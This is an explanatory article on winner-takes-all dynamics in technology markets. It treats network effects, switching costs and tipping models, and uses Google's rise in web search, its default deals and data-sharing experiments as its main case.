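# Winner-takes-all dynamics in technology markets and competition between AI firms

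## What makes a market winner-takes-all, and why are digital markets prone to it?

In a winner-takes-all market, one firm ends up with nearly all the customers or nearly all the profit, even if its product is only a little better than the next one. The standard example is web search, where Google handles about 90 percent of searches. In most markets, such as those for bread, steel and hotel rooms, many companies compete, and a bakery with slightly better bread gets slightly more customers. Since the 1980s economists have worked out why some markets behave differently, and most of their examples come from technology, including telephones, operating systems, game consoles and payment cards. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer requests in conversation, raise the questions of whether one firm will end up with that market too and whether its dominance would make AI safer or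 more dangerous.

Some of the early work concerned people instead of firms. Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" dealt with performers who are far more successful than their colleagues. As Adler (2005) summarises it in *Stardom and Talent*, Rosen's view is that stars are more talented than the rest, but that the gap in success is far wider than the gap in talent. Recording makes this possible because a singer can sell an album to ten million people with hardly more work than selling it to ten thousand, so listeners who slightly prefer that singer need not settle for the second best. Adler, by contrast, thinks that someone can become a star without being more talented than the competition. In *The Winner-Take-All Society*, Robert Frank and Philip Cook add that people can remember only so many names, and that performers and firms compete to be among them. Ackerman (2000)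 describes this limit as "mental shelf space".

### Economies of scale

Software, like a recording, costs little to copy. This gives its makers economies of scale, meaning that average cost falls as a firm serves more customers. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1996) writes that the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later disk cost $3. The average cost per copy is therefore $53 at one million copies, $8 at ten million, and $4 at fifty million. If Microsoft sold fifty million copies, a rival that sold one million copies of an equally good program would have to charge about thirteen times as much to break even.

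Arthur contrasts this with the economy that Alfred Marshall described in the 1880s and 1890s. A coffee plantation that keeps expanding eventually has to use worse land, which raises its costs. As a result, the market is shared among many plantations. Software companies don't face this limit when they expand.

Additional scale eventually matters less, though. The average cost of a disk falls only from $4 to $3.50 between fifty million copies and a hundred million, and a second firm with fifty million customers can still compete despite that difference. Economies of scale therefore exclude small competitors much more reliably than a second large one.

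### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, begin with the telephone, whose usefulness depends on how many other households and businesses have one. Economists call this a direct network effect. Network effects can also be indirect. Someone choosing a personal computer cares how many other people own the same kind, because developers write more software for computers with more owners.

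In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of expected size y. Buyers have to guess y because they buy before they know how large each network will be. Katz and Shapiro look for outcomes in which these guesses come true, and there may be several. Two incompatible products can share the market equally if buyers expect them to, but if buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate.

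Their equations imply that a rival can end up with no sales only if the network, at the winner's size, adds at least as much value as the product alone has for the keenest buyer. Telephones easily meet this condition, since a telephone is worth almost nothing with nobody to call, but a word processor might not, because it is useful on its own.

Many networks join two different groups. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, argue that most markets with network effects may be two-sided in this way. Players want a console that has games, and developers write games for consoles that have players, so a newcomer with neither faces a chicken-and-egg problem. Companies usually solve it by losing money on one of the groups. In the 2002 working version of the paper, Rochet and Tirole describe how Sony, Sega and Nintendo took losses on players and made their money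 from developers, through royalties on games and fees for development kits. Makers of PC operating systems did the reverse, courting developers and charging consumers.

*Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* estimates how much indirect network effects concentrated the market for 32/64-bit game consoles. The paper fits a model of the market to demand data and finds that the simulated market is much less concentrated when the indirect network effect is removed. Consumers also tended to pick the console they expected to win, much as Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe the same console market without indirect network effects.

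### Data, switching costs and defaults

In a data feedback loop, more users produce more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. This resembles a network effect, but the users need not care about one another. The usual example is a search engine's click-and-query data, the records of what people typed and which results they chose. Engineers can use these records to decide which pages should come first. The general idea is older than search engines. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, takes the phrase "learning by using" from the economist Nathan Rosenberg and gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once their designers had experience from flights. The strength of such a loop depends on how much new data add to what the engineers already know.

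A switching cost is the money, time or effort it takes a user to change supplier. CCCOnline's *Competing When Network Effects Matter* gives the example of the auction site eBay, where sellers who leave lose the ratings that made buyers trust them. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), the standard survey of the subject, includes some surprisingly high estimates of switching costs. One study of breakfast cereal put the average cost of changing brands at $3.43, more than the price of any brand, presumably mostly because of habit.

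Switching costs alone need not produce a monopoly. No single brand has taken the cereal market, for example. Farrell and Klemperer explain that a firm with many existing customers is tempted to keep its price high and profit from them, which leaves new customers to smaller rivals, so large shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow. Switching costs do make it hard to enter on a large scale, because that requires winning over people who already have a supplier. They are a bigger obstacle to competition where something else, such as a network effect, has already given one firm a lead, which switching costs then help it keep.

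An experience good is a product whose quality people can judge only after using it, so someone who has found one that works has a reason to stay with it.

A default is the service a device or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. Changing it may take less than a minute, but Farrell and Klemperer point out that switching costs can also be psychological. They cite findings that people shift their preferences toward products they chose earlier or were given. A default search engine fits that description fairly well.

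Digital markets are prone to concentration because they often combine several of these causes. Arthur argues that high technology has large up-front costs, products that have to work with a network of other users, and customers who invest in learning a system and then prefer to update their skills instead of starting again. An auction site benefits from scale, network effects and switching costs, whereas a steel mill benefits only from scale. The site's software costs about the same for a thousand traders as for a million, buyers and sellers attract each other, and sellers cannot take their ratings elsewhere.

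### A small model of tipping

A market tips when one firm gets far enough ahead that its lead reinforces itself and the market moves toward that firm. A worked example shows how large the lead must be.

Suppose that everyone uses one of two services, A and B. Write t for how much a given user prefers A for its own sake, and let these tastes be spread evenly from −1 (the keenest fan of B) to 1 (the keenest fan of A). Write q for A's lead in quality, x for A's current share of users, and b for the strength of the network effect. A user picks A if

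t + q + b(2x − 1) > 0.

The expression 2x − 1 is simply A's share minus B's share. It is zero when the two are level and 1 when everybody uses A. Now let all the users look at the current shares and choose again. Because tastes are spread evenly, A's share in the next round is

1/2 + q/2 + b(x − 1/2),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The table starts A at 60 percent each time.

| Network effect b | A's quality lead q | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the end |
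|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.25 | 50.6 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 60 | 65 | 72.5 | 83.75 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | −0.05 | 60 | 62.5 | 66.25 | 71.9 | 80.3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | −0.15 | 60 | 57.5 | 53.75 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 0 |

When the two services are equally good, each round multiplies the gap between A's share and 50 percent by b. If A has 60 percent of the market, its share falls to 55 percent in the next round when b is 0.5 and rises to 65 percent when b is 1.5. The dividing line is b = 1, where A would be just attractive enough to win over B's keenest fan if everyone else used A.

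In the bottom two rows, A is the worse service. With b at 1.5 and A at 60 percent, B wins only if it is better by more than 0.1, which is a twentieth of the whole range of tastes. If B is better by 0.05, A still takes the market. In general, B's advantage has to exceed (b − 1)(2x − 1), so B needs a larger advantage as A grows. With b still at 1.5, the threshold rises to 0.25 when A has 75 percent and 0.5 when A has everyone.

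A market can also look winner-takes-all without tipping. Suppose A is better by 0.1. With no network effect, A settles at 55 percent of the market. With b at 0.5 it settles at 60 percent, and with b at 0.9 it takes 100 percent, whatever share it started with. In that last case, the network effect has turned a small lead in quality into a very large lead in customers. So someone who knows only that one firm has the whole market cannot tell whether it won by being better or by being early.

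Economists have long argued about whether inferior products really do win. Their favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became dominant through small historical accidents and survived although better layouts existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reply that the evidence for better layouts is weak, and that QWERTY's disadvantage may be a few percent. Farrell and Klemperer, who review the dispute, point out that even new typists, who have nothing to unlearn, choose QWERTY. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY slows them by 5 percent, the network effect must be worth at least 1 percent of their earnings.

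A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and denies that any of the claimed examples of lock-in is a market failure. The arithmetic above partly supports both sides. A worse leader can survive, but only if the quality gap stays below (b − 1)(2x − 1). A slightly worse leader could plausibly survive, but a far worse one would need a very strong network effect.

In the example, people can freely reconsider their choice in every round. In Arthur's best-known model, by contrast, each buyer chooses once and for good. The model appeared in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Four leading journals rejected the original 1983 version over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page.

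In this model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each technology improves every time somebody adopts it. While the two are close, all buyers follow their own taste, and A's lead rises and falls at random. But if A gets far enough ahead, it has improved so much that even the buyers who naturally prefer B choose it, and from then on everyone adopts A. If a lead of ten adoptions is enough for either technology to win over the other's buyers, each technology wins half the time. An economist who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate those odds but couldn't predict the winner, because the result depends on which buyers happen to arrive early.

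### What keeps a market from tipping

Many markets with network effects never tip. One reason is multi-homing, which means using competing services at the same time. Many shops accept both Visa and American Express, and some people carry both cards, so the larger network does not shut out the smaller one. Multi-homing was more expensive for early American telephone customers. The dominant Bell system refused to connect calls to the small independent companies, and Farrell and Klemperer report that some people subscribed to both Bell and an independent.

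Multi-homing also affects prices. Rochet and Tirole explain that when Visa lowers what merchants pay, merchants become more tempted to refuse the costlier American Express card if many American Express customers also have a Visa card. A leading firm therefore has a motive to forbid multi-homing by contract. Farrell and Klemperer cite Carl Shapiro's argument that such exclusive deals are especially threatening in network markets.

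Varied tastes also work against tipping. If the tastes in the example run from −2 to 2 and b stays at 1.5, A's share falls from 60 percent to 57.5 and then drifts back toward 50. Arthur's 1983 paper gives a real case from cotton spinning, where two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s. The mule was less efficient, but the ring could spin only a narrow range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, so both machines kept their buyers. Arthur also notes that the benefits of growth can run out. Once extra users no longer improve the leading technology, two technologies can coexist.

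Compatibility removes the network advantage more directly. Two products are compatible if their users can share the benefits of one network, as when telephone companies connect each other's calls. A customer of a small but connected telephone company can reach everybody, so the company's size stops mattering, and the term b(2x − 1) drops out of the example. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the similar example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting lines also use it.

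When all products are compatible, Katz and Shapiro's model has only one outcome, in which the firms divide the market equally. In the model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

After a market has tipped, a challenger usually needs a new technology to displace the leader. Arthur estimates that a new product often has to be two or three times better in some respect, such as price or speed, to dislodge a rival whose customers are locked in. But technology comes in waves, and Arthur thinks a lock-in lasts only as long as its wave.

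### How DOS displaced CP/M

A displacement of this sort happened early in the history of the personal computer. CP/M was the first operating system on the market, and by 1979 it was well established. It also had a network advantage because, as Katz and Shapiro mention, its design allowed several brands of computer to run the same programs, so software writers could reach the customers of many manufacturers at once. In 1980 Microsoft made a deal to supply an operating system, DOS, for IBM's personal computer. Arthur writes that for a year or two it was not at all clear which system would win.

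DOS did not win on quality. Arthur recalls that computer professionals derided it, and he calls the IBM PC of the time a kludge, meaning a clumsy improvisation. But in a 1994 article excerpted on the website Living Economics, Katz and Shapiro suggest that the IBM PC succeeded partly because IBM's reputation led consumers to expect it to. Software companies such as Lotus wrote for DOS because its base of users was growing, their programs brought in more users, and DOS and the IBM PC together came to dominate a large part of the market.

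Farrell and Klemperer list conditions under which a newcomer can overcome an established network. Rapid growth is one, because new buyers soon outnumber the old ones. A large player can also lead a bandwagon, and when existing products are in disarray, a strong leader can offer coordination. All three conditions were present in the personal computer market of the early 1980s and helped the newcomer displace CP/M. They also limit how far the case applies to other markets. CP/M led a young and fragmented market, and a newcomer facing a leader with hundreds of millions of settled users could not count on new buyers soon outnumbering them.

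IBM did not keep its lead either. It let other manufacturers build machines that ran the same software, and control of the standard passed to Microsoft and to Intel, which made the processors. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson report that IBM set up its new business as a free-standing unit, which at first competed very successfully with the entrants. As the unit grew, it had to share important assets with IBM's older business, and the two came into severe conflict. IBM eventually gave the old business control over the new one, which effectively crippled the new business. Bresnahan and colleagues found the same sequence at Microsoft. A dominant firm may see a new technology coming, build a good product for it, and still lose its place because the new product conflicts with the old one.

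### Competition in the market and competition for it

Bakeries compete for every sale, which economists call competition in the market. When a market is going to tip, firms compete mainly before it does, to win all the customers. Economists call this competition for the market.

Competition to become the winner can be fierce. Farrell and Klemperer observe that buyers care less about finding the product that suits them and more about joining the expected winner, so a firm cannot rely on a loyal niche. Firms sell cheaply or below cost to win early customers and expect to earn the money back later. Netscape gave away its web browser in the 1990s and won 70 percent of the market, according to Arthur. In the simplest models, firms pass their future monopoly profits on to customers in advance through low early prices, and a series of temporary monopolies serves buyers about as well as ordinary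 competition would.

Farrell and Klemperer doubt that it usually goes that way. The bargains go to early customers while later ones pay the high prices, and early customers' preferences settle which product everybody gets. The next contest may also not be a fair one. Netscape's browser threatened to weaken the hold that Windows had through its huge stock of programs, and American courts found that Microsoft had broken the law to protect that hold. (Farrell worked on the case for the Justice Department.)

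For these reasons Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that promote compatibility. They also describe how an incumbent can keep a market without doing anything improper. Suppose buyers know that one firm could always make the best product if it had to, and could win the market back after losing any one group of customers. They may then all rationally buy from that firm, since nobody wants to join a network that will lose. The firm keeps the market without ever making the best product or offering a low price.

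## How did Google come to handle about 90 percent of web searches?

### How a search engine works

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a question. A program called a crawler visits web pages, follows their links to further pages and saves copies. The company uses these copies to build an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, like the index of a book. When someone searches for "roofer", the engine looks up the word, finds perhaps millions of pages, and chooses which ten to show first, a step called ranking.

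Crawling and indexing the web is close to a fixed cost, because the web is the same size whether a search engine has a thousand users or a billion. *Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google Regarding the Search Market* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020) puts Google's index at 500 to 600 billion pages. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, according to the website Colorlib. If maintaining the index cost a hypothetical $5 billion a year, Google would pay at most a tenth of a cent per search. An engine with the same index and a hundredth as many searches would pay about ten cents per search. The cost of answering searches, however, grows with traffic, because an engine needs more computers to handle more searches.

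A search engine's rankings improve as people use it. If people who search for "roofer" rarely click on results about plumbing, the engine learns to stop showing those results. This learning drives the data feedback loop, but Scott Morton and Dinielli point out that the loop can weaken as an engine grows. After enough searches for "roofer", another one improves the results very little, but a small engine may never reach that point for less common searches. Even on Google, 15 percent of each day's searches are new, according to Colorlib, so Google has no records of those exact searches to use.

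### How it earns money

Users search for free while advertisers pay, usually when someone clicks on their ad. An auction decides whose ad appears. In simplified form, the auction Google adopted in 2002 multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance that a user will click on the ad. The advertiser with the highest result wins and pays just enough per click to stay ahead of the runner-up.

Suppose one roofer bids $4 per click and has a 2 percent chance of a click, while another bids $3 and has a 4 percent chance. Multiplying bid by chance gives 8 cents for the first and 12 cents for the second, so the second roofer wins despite the lower bid. The winner pays $2 per click, because 4 percent of $2 equals the first roofer's 8 cents, and the engine earns 8 cents on average each time it shows the ad. If a third roofer joins with a product of 11 cents, the second roofer still wins but pays $2.75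 per click, and the engine's average rises to 11 cents.

An engine with more advertisers can earn more from the same search. Advertisers prefer an engine with many users, which is an indirect network effect. A large engine also has more data for predicting clicks, so it can choose ads better. Google's advertising revenue was $294.7 billion in 2025, by Colorlib's count. That total includes YouTube ads, so Google earned less than six cents per search on average.

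### How Google overtook AltaVista and Yahoo

Google started in 1998 with hardly any users, three years after AltaVista. Yahoo still led the market in the early 2000s, followed by Microsoft's MSN, according to Tooltester, a website that reviews online tools. Google overtook them all, so having the most users did not make a search engine unbeatable.

Its main advantage was a better way of ranking. Early engines such as AltaVista relied heavily on the words on a page, so a site could climb the rankings by repeating popular ones. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also used the links between pages, on the theory that a link is a kind of recommendation and that a recommendation from an important page should count for more. Their method, PageRank, gives each page the score

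(1 − d)/N + d × (the sum, over all pages linking to it, of that page's score divided by its number of links),

where N is the number of pages and d is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 0.09 and three links thus adds 0.0255 to the score of each page it links to. The scores depend on one another, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until they settle.

Anyone with a crawler could collect these links, so Google did not need millions of users to get the information that improved its results. Its rivals' larger audiences therefore protected them less than they might have if better results had depended on data about users' queries and clicks.

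Yahoo also helped Google grow. It began as a hand-compiled directory and bought search results from other companies. In 2000 it chose Google as its supplier, which brought Google's results to Yahoo's much larger audience. Yahoo later bought several search companies, acquiring AltaVista in the process. It replaced Google with its own engine in 2004, but by then many people were going straight to Google.

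Google's rise shows that a newcomer can overcome a rival's lead in users, at least with a much better method in a young market. Fewer than 200 million people were online in 1998, compared with about a billion in 2005, so most of Google's eventual users weren't already used to another search engine. As with DOS and CP/M, new customers soon outnumbered the old ones. A challenger to Google today would face a leader with far more users and records, in a market where most people already have a search engine.

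### How Google secured its distribution

At first, people mostly reached Google by typing its address. In December 2000 it released a toolbar that added a Google search box to Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser. The toolbar was useful, but relying on it was precarious because Microsoft controlled the browser and had its own search engine. When Microsoft planned to make that engine the default in a new version of Internet Explorer in 2006, Google objected to the US Justice Department. The department saw little cause for concern because users could easily change the setting, which is much the same argument Google later used in its own defence.

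Google then built products whose default search engine it could set itself. It bought Android, an operating system for phones, in 2005 and launched the Chrome browser in 2008. It offered Android to phone makers for free, but a manufacturer that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google's search box and browser. Google paid many manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue. Scott Morton and Dinielli argue that these terms kept rival engines from reaching enough users to improve.

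Google paid other companies to make its search engine the default in their browsers. Its largest partner is Apple, which has used Google in its Safari browser since 2003. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has also relied on Google's payments for most of its income. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's spending on defaults in browsers and Android devices at $26 billion in 2021, or about 18 percent of its revenue from search advertising that year. Google paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022, according to court documents.

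### Why the larger engine can outbid the smaller one

A witness at Google's antitrust trial revealed that Google pays Apple 36 percent of its revenue from searches in Safari. If Google earned six cents per search, it would pay Apple about 2.2 cents. A rival that earned three cents per search would have to give up 72 percent of its revenue to match that payment.

Scott Morton and Dinielli go further and argue that a large engine gains by keeping its rivals small. In an example with invented numbers, two browsers, A and B, each bring 10 billion searches a year, and their makers sell the default to the highest bidder. A large engine earns six cents per search however many browsers it wins. A small one has 5 billion searches of its own and earns three cents on each. It would earn four cents per search if it won one browser and five if it won both, because more searches improve its results and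 its ads.

| | Small engine bids for browser A | Small engine has A and bids for B |
|---|---|---|
| Its revenue before | $150 million | $600 million |
| Its revenue if it wins | $600 million | $1,250 million |
| The most it can bid | $450 million | $650 million |
| The most the large engine can bid | $600 million | $600 million |

The large engine wins browser A by paying slightly more than $450 million. The small engine stays small, so the large one can win B for the same price. But if the small engine got A first, it could outbid the large one for B. The large engine therefore has a reason to want A beyond its advertising revenue. Bidding for both browsers together wouldn't help the small engine, because the pair is worth $1.1 billion to it and $1.2 billion to the large one.

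This argument depends on how much scale raises revenue per search. If the small engine earned three cents no matter how much traffic it gained, the large engine would still win both browsers, but it would gain nothing by holding its rival back. The example also assumes that people keep the default they are given. If many switched back to the large engine, the default would be worth less to the small one.

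### What happened to the challengers

Microsoft had the money to bid and owned the browser that came with Windows. It relaunched its search engine as Bing in June 2009. Soon afterwards, StatCounter (2009), a web analytics company, reported that Bing had passed Yahoo to reach 16.28 percent of the US market and 5.62 percent worldwide. The early interest faded, and Bing averaged only 8.03 percent of the US market in 2010, according to MPG One's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which averages StatCounter's monthly data. Microsoft's online division, which included Bing, lost more than $2 billion in 2010 and again in 2011.

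Microsoft also agreed to supply Yahoo's search results, which gave Bing more searches to learn from. Bing and Yahoo together had 18.2 percent of the US market in 2014. Their combined share had fallen to 10 percent by 2022, despite years of further investment.

One likely reason is the move to phones. Mobile devices accounted for 27 percent of web traffic worldwide in 2014 and 58 percent in 2022, according to MPG One. Microsoft could make Bing the default on Windows computers, but its own phones sold poorly, and Google was the default on both Android phones and iPhones. At the end of 2024, Bing had 11.92 percent of desktop searches worldwide and 0.84 percent of mobile ones, according to StatCounter figures listed in *Worldwide Search Engine Market Share 2024* (engine, 2025), a post by an administrator of the forum WebmasterWorld.

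Smaller companies fared worse. Former Google engineers launched Cuil in 2008 with an index they described as the world's largest, but its results disappointed users and it closed in 2010. DuckDuckGo, which promises privacy and takes many of its results from Bing, has survived, but its US share peaked at 2.42 percent in 2021 and has averaged 1.73 percent in 2026.

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva, which sold subscriptions to its search engine instead of showing ads. Neeva closed the search engine in 2023, about two years after launching it. The founders wrote that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine. This fits the idea that search is an experience good, since people have to try a search engine to know whether they like it.

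### Google's account and its critics' account

Google attributes its success to quality. According to Allcott and colleagues, Google argues that competition is "only a click away" and that additional data bring only modest benefits. In its appeal against a 2024 ruling that it had illegally maintained a monopoly, Google writes that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. It says that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue, and that both remained free to promote other engines.

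Google's favourite example is Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, made Yahoo the default search engine in the United States in 2014 and returned to Google in 2017 because, Google says, users wanted it. MPG One's averages are consistent with this. Yahoo's US share rose only from 8.29 percent in 2014 to 8.68 percent in 2015, the first full year of the arrangement, and had fallen to 5.01 percent by 2017. But most Americans used other browsers, so these figures don't measure how many Firefox users switched back to Google.

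The critics accept that Google is good, but Scott Morton and Dinielli argue that its quality comes partly from its scale, and that it denied rivals the same scale through contracts and by buying companies they relied on. Scott Morton is a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The two wrote their paper for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supports action against large technology companies, and based it mainly on evidence from British and European investigations.

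The timing supports Google's account of how it became dominant. StatCounter put its worldwide share at 87.62 percent in June 2009, when Chrome was nine months old and very few people had an Android phone. Chrome and Android therefore can't explain most of Google's rise, although its toolbar and early deals with browser makers may have contributed. Critics have a stronger case about the years since. By 2009 Google had the revenue to outbid everyone for default placement, and its US share rose from 80 percent in 2014 to almost 89 percent in 2023. Some of that increase may reflect a better product, and experiments with real users can help separate the effect of quality from the effect of defaults.

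### What the 90 percent measures

The most widely quoted market shares come from StatCounter. The table shows them in percent, combining figures from MPG One and WebmasterWorld with a desktop estimate from Search Engine Journal, a trade publication.

| Market | Period | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, all devices | September 2026 | 89.94 | 5.29 |
| United States, all devices | January to September 2026 | 85.39 | 9.53 |
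| Worldwide, desktop | undated | about 82 | over 10 |
| Worldwide, mobile | end of 2024 | 93.88 | 0.84 |

Bing's average worldwide share for 2026 so far is 4.85 percent, its highest yearly figure since at least 2010 and 0.8 points above 2025. Desktop computers' share of web traffic also rose, from 40 percent to 46 percent. If Bing's share on each type of device had stayed where it was at the end of 2024, the shift toward desktops would still have raised its overall share by about 0.7 points. Much of Bing's apparent gain may therefore come from a change in which devices people use.

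None of these figures is a direct count of searches. According to StatCounter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company has tracking code on more than a million websites and records a visit when someone clicks through from a search engine to one of them. A search that leads to clicks on three of these sites therefore counts as three visits, while a search that ends without a click isn't counted. About 68 percent of Google searches in the United States ended without a click in early 2026, according to Colorlib. If searches end this way more often on Google than on Bing, StatCounter understates Google's share of searches.

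The worldwide figure also gives too little weight to China, where the government blocks Google. StatCounter doesn't adjust its data for the number of internet users in each country. In July 2022 China supplied 4 percent of the page views in StatCounter's sample (213 million of 5.3 billion), half as many as Turkey, although China has about a fifth of the world's internet users. This is why Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, has only 0.44 percent of the worldwide market in these statistics.

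The 90 percent figure also leaves out AI assistants. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" now number about a fifth of Google's queries. Counting these would lower Google's share from 90 percent to about 76 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines StatCounter's click data with OpenAI's own count of queries that resemble searches.

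## Is Google ahead because of quality, data or defaults?

Google may lead because its engineers built a better search engine, because its records of past searches improve its results, or because it is the default on most phones and browsers. Market shares alone cannot separate these explanations, since a default brings in searches, searches produce records, and records can improve the results. Researchers have therefore run experiments. One team took data away from a search engine to see how much worse its results became, and another paid Google users to try Bing.

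### How a data advantage could tip the market

Argenton and Prüfer (2012), in *Search engine competition with network externalities*, argued that search data push the market toward a single firm, and proposed that search engines should share their data on past searches. Their simple model produced market shares much like the real ones since 2003, but it was static, so it could not properly show how firms' investments change over time. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, built a dynamic model to show this.

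In the newer model, two firms charge users nothing and earn revenue in proportion to their market shares. If firm 1's quality exceeds firm 2's by Δ, firm 1's share is (1 + Δ)/2, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The firms take turns investing. A firm that has a share D of the users and wants to raise its quality by x pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve the product at all and α measures how much user data help. The second term creates the data feedback loop, because a firm with more users pays less for the same improvement.

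If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, an improvement of 0.2 costs 0.04 for a firm with 80 percent of the users and 0.10 for a firm with 20 percent. The improvement wins either firm another tenth of the market, which is worth 0.10, so the large firm profits and the small one only breaks even.

Now suppose the firms start level, firm 1 invests first, and each looks only one turn ahead. The most profitable improvement is then D/2, which makes the investing firm's share a quarter larger. The table shows firm 1's share in percent, first when each firm can use only its own data and then when both can use everyone's.

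| Round | Own data: after firm 1 invests | Own data: after firm 2 invests | Shared data: after firm 1 invests | Shared data: after firm 2 invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.4 | 58.0 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 65.6 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 75 | 50 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 75 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

Without data sharing, firm 2 wins back fewer users in each round than firm 1 has just gained, and it loses its last users in round 6. Firm 2 then stops investing because even a first small improvement would cost as much as it earned. Firm 1 also stops because it already has every user. With shared data, both firms pay the same for the same improvement, so neither gains a permanent lead and both keep investing.

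Prüfer and Schottmüller prove more generally that if firms compete for long enough, the market tips from almost any starting difference in quality, and the loser never regains more than a negligible share. They find that sharing data removes the cause of the tipping, but that society is likely to gain overall only if the data effect is strong enough.

Users in this model pick the service they like best at the time. They don't have to guess what other people will choose, unlike the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model of network effects. A rival also can't copy the leader's advantage by hiring its staff. Prüfer and Schottmüller point out that an aircraft maker can recruit a competitor's engineers and gain much of what they have learned, but a search engine that hires Google's programmers does not get Google's records.

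The theory is weakest in how it treats large amounts of data. D is a share of users, so a firm with a tenth of the market has the same handicap whether it handles a million searches or a trillion. Quality in the model also has no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if it did, the smaller firm could catch up once the leader got close to the limit. Something similar happens in standard models of learning in manufacturing, where the leader's costs eventually stop falling and the follower's costs fall to the same level. So the theory fits search only if an engine that already has a lot of data still gains much from more.

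Data feedback also cannot explain how Google first got ahead, since Google began using its click records only in 2001, according to Prüfer and Schottmüller.

### What happened when Cliqz used less of its data

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested how much click-and-query data matter to a small search engine. They worked with Cliqz, a privacy-oriented company in Munich that had built its own web index. Simply comparing Cliqz with Google wouldn't show whether any advantage in Google's results came from its data, its index or its algorithm. Cliqz therefore ran the same queries repeatedly with the same index and algorithm, and varied only how much of its click data the algorithm could use.

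The queries came from German users of Cliqz's software, which recorded what they typed into any search engine during one week in April 2020. Klein and colleagues ranked the queries by popularity, divided them into five groups and drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 queries using twelve different shares of its click records, from 0.1 to 100 percent. For each share, it multiplied the number of recorded clicks on a page by that percentage and rounded down. A page with ten clicks was left with five at 50 percent, one at 10 percent and none at 1 percent.

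Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced which list. The table combines the popularity groups with the average ratings from the supplement to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*. In these ratings, Cliqz uses all its data.

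| Queries | Share of distinct queries | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Cliqz | Bing | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 6.13 | 6.40 | 6.32 |
| Popular | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 5.97 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Less popular | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 5.94 | 6.08 | 6.16 |
| Rare | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 4.99 | 5.53 | 5.77 |
| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 4.70 | 5.46 | 5.70 |

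For the three more popular groups of queries, Cliqz's results improved with more data until it was using about 20 percent of its records, and hardly improved after that. For the two rarer groups, the results were still improving at 100 percent. In the supplement's estimates, which adjust for differences between raters and between queries, going from half the data to all of it raised the average rating by 0.31 points for the rarest queries and 0.13 for the next rarest, but by no more than 0.05 for any other group.

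Rare queries matter because the two rarer groups made up 74 percent of traffic. Cliqz trailed Google by about 0.2 points in each of the more popular groups, but by 0.78 points for rare queries and a full point for the rarest. Weighting each group by its traffic gives average ratings of about 5.9 for Google, 5.7 for Bing and 5.1 for Cliqz. The rarer queries account for more than 90 percent of the gap between Cliqz and Google.

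Klein and colleagues also checked the pattern without relying on human judgement, by measuring the overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's. The overlap also levelled off early for popular queries and kept rising for rare ones. Even for the most popular queries it never went much above 65 percent, although raters liked the two engines' results about equally, so many queries evidently have more than one good set of answers.

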